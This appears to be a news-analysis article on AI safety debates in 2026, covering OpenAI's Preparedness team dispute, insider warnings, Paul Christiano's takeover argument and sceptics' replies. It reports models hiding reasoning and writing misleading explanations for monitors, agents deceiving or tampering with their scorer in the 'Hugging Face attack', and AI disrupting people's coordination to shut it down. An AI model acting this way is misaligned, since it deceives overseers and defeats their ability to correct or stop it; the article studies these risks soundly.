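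Accounts still conflict over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved the team at the end of July. Dent (2026) relayed the initial explanation, that this was part of a restructuring, in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI then denied the report, and Constantin (2026) updated her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, to include the denial. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its leaders in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

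These accounts may describe the same change. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the Financial Times said that the work had moved to existing teams and that the former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had stayed to study AI that improves itself. Both sides agree that the specialists are still at work, but they disagree about whether a central team still exists, and no outsider has settled the matter. The difference matters because specialists spread over several departments may find it harder to oppose a release together. OpenAI had also dissolved three earlier groups concerned with long-term risks in about two years.

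On 24 November Axios published warnings from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said unreleased models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders thought the companies could solve the problem, and others wanted them to stop training new models.

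The sources were anonymous and the tests are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how typical the failures were. Employees who aren't worried also have less reason to contact a journalist. Still, some of the claims match what OpenAI had already admitted about July. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* gives the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic is right about that, since OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

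Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had a similar experience over a different issue, the military use of AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), he spent two months campaigning inside the company and persuaded its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was resisting government pressure for unrestricted military use of its models. Despite winning Dean's support, Turner resigned.

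### Christiano's case that AI could take over

Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued that human control would become harder as machines took over most work, now thinks that people could lose it suddenly. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that has the final say on the company's releases. He gave three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, speaking for himself. By a takeover Christiano means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. His argument goes roughly like this:

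1. Developers train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.
2. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and developers cannot yet count on any other remedy.
3. AI is starting to automate AI research, so models could improve much faster within a year or two.
4. There could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster.
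5. If agents like these came to see people as an obstacle, they might try to take control, and could succeed.

The Hugging Face attack is his main evidence for the first two steps. He thinks it followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely.

His third step relies on how fast AI has improved. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems now did around 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half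 two months before, but said he had little confidence in the data.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) summarises three of the board member's reasons for doubting the common assumption that someone would switch the AI off. Enough people have to agree to a shutdown, going without AI is risky while other companies and countries keep using theirs, and the AI could disrupt people's efforts to coordinate. For example, if officials suspected the agents that defend a country's computer networks, switching them off would leave the networks exposed to rivals' agents. The evidence would probably be ambiguous, and some of the officials would be getting their information from the agents they suspected. OpenAI took weeks to act in July even though it faced none of these difficulties, since it owned the agents involved, did not depend on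 them and needed nobody's permission.

Christiano says there is a "high risk" of a takeover within three years, and some risk even within six to 12 months. He thinks the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He expects them to go a little slower than that, which would make the risk lower but still exceptionally high. He accepts that any such figure is subjective. In September, according to Gizmodo, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, up from 4% in the first, so he already expected the danger to grow.

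Paul Christiano wants companies to slow down now, until they and governments have the security and institutions to slow down sharply later. His third lecture called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. The Alignment Research Center, which he runs, is working on a fallback in case present safety methods fail. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts the fallback's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

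In November Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked AI developers how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". His concern does not depend on when such AI arrives. He counts the July incident as a significant loss of control and thinks something similar could happen in financial markets. He pointed to a declaration that the leaders of Finland and Norway announced in September, which calls for compulsory tests before release and for laws to keep systems that fail them off the market. This would shift the burden of proof to developers, as certification does for aircraft makers. A law limited to released models would miss those a company uses only internally.

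### What sceptics can answer

Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissing as "not grounded on science" a figure of 10% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who introduced Christiano's lectures. The criticism is fair, and Christiano says much the same about his own figure, but it applies equally to a very low figure, so it gives no reason to feel safe. Gizmodo noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, but considered it cynical to say only that. Nvidia likewise earns more when companies train more AI.

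A better objection is that Christiano goes too far in inferring a risk of AI takeover from cheating. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, often coordinated badly, and gained nothing from their effort. Christiano says they lacked the ambition to take over and did not view people as obstacles, which is most of the difference between cheating and attempting a takeover. He also says that the incidents so far have caused only "very small-scale harms". OpenAI adds that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack.

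Christiano's best answer is that an agent may not need a new ambition to come into conflict with people. Wanting a high score is enough if people control the scoring. The agents at OpenAI tried to deceive or tamper with their scorer, which was a program, as soon as they thought it would fail them. The answer makes it plausible that more capable agents would also deceive their supervisors. It is weaker support for the idea that they would seize a country, since cheating quietly would usually be a safer way to get the score.

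Christiano's forecast of rapid progress is also open to doubt. AI improved quickly in mathematics partly because a program can check the answers. He concedes that machine-learning research is messier and limited by computing power, but points out that it attracts far more money. He says that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic studying its internal data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results. If so, the people best informed about the risk cannot show the public why they are worried.

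In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Hinton used to say that AI might outsmart people within ten years. He now hears from Christiano that it could take 18 months, and calls that terrifying. He planned to tell the European Union's 27 leaders this at their first summit devoted to AI, in Dublin on 13 November. They had given him a place in the opening session, but most had come to discuss how Europe could catch up with the United States and China.
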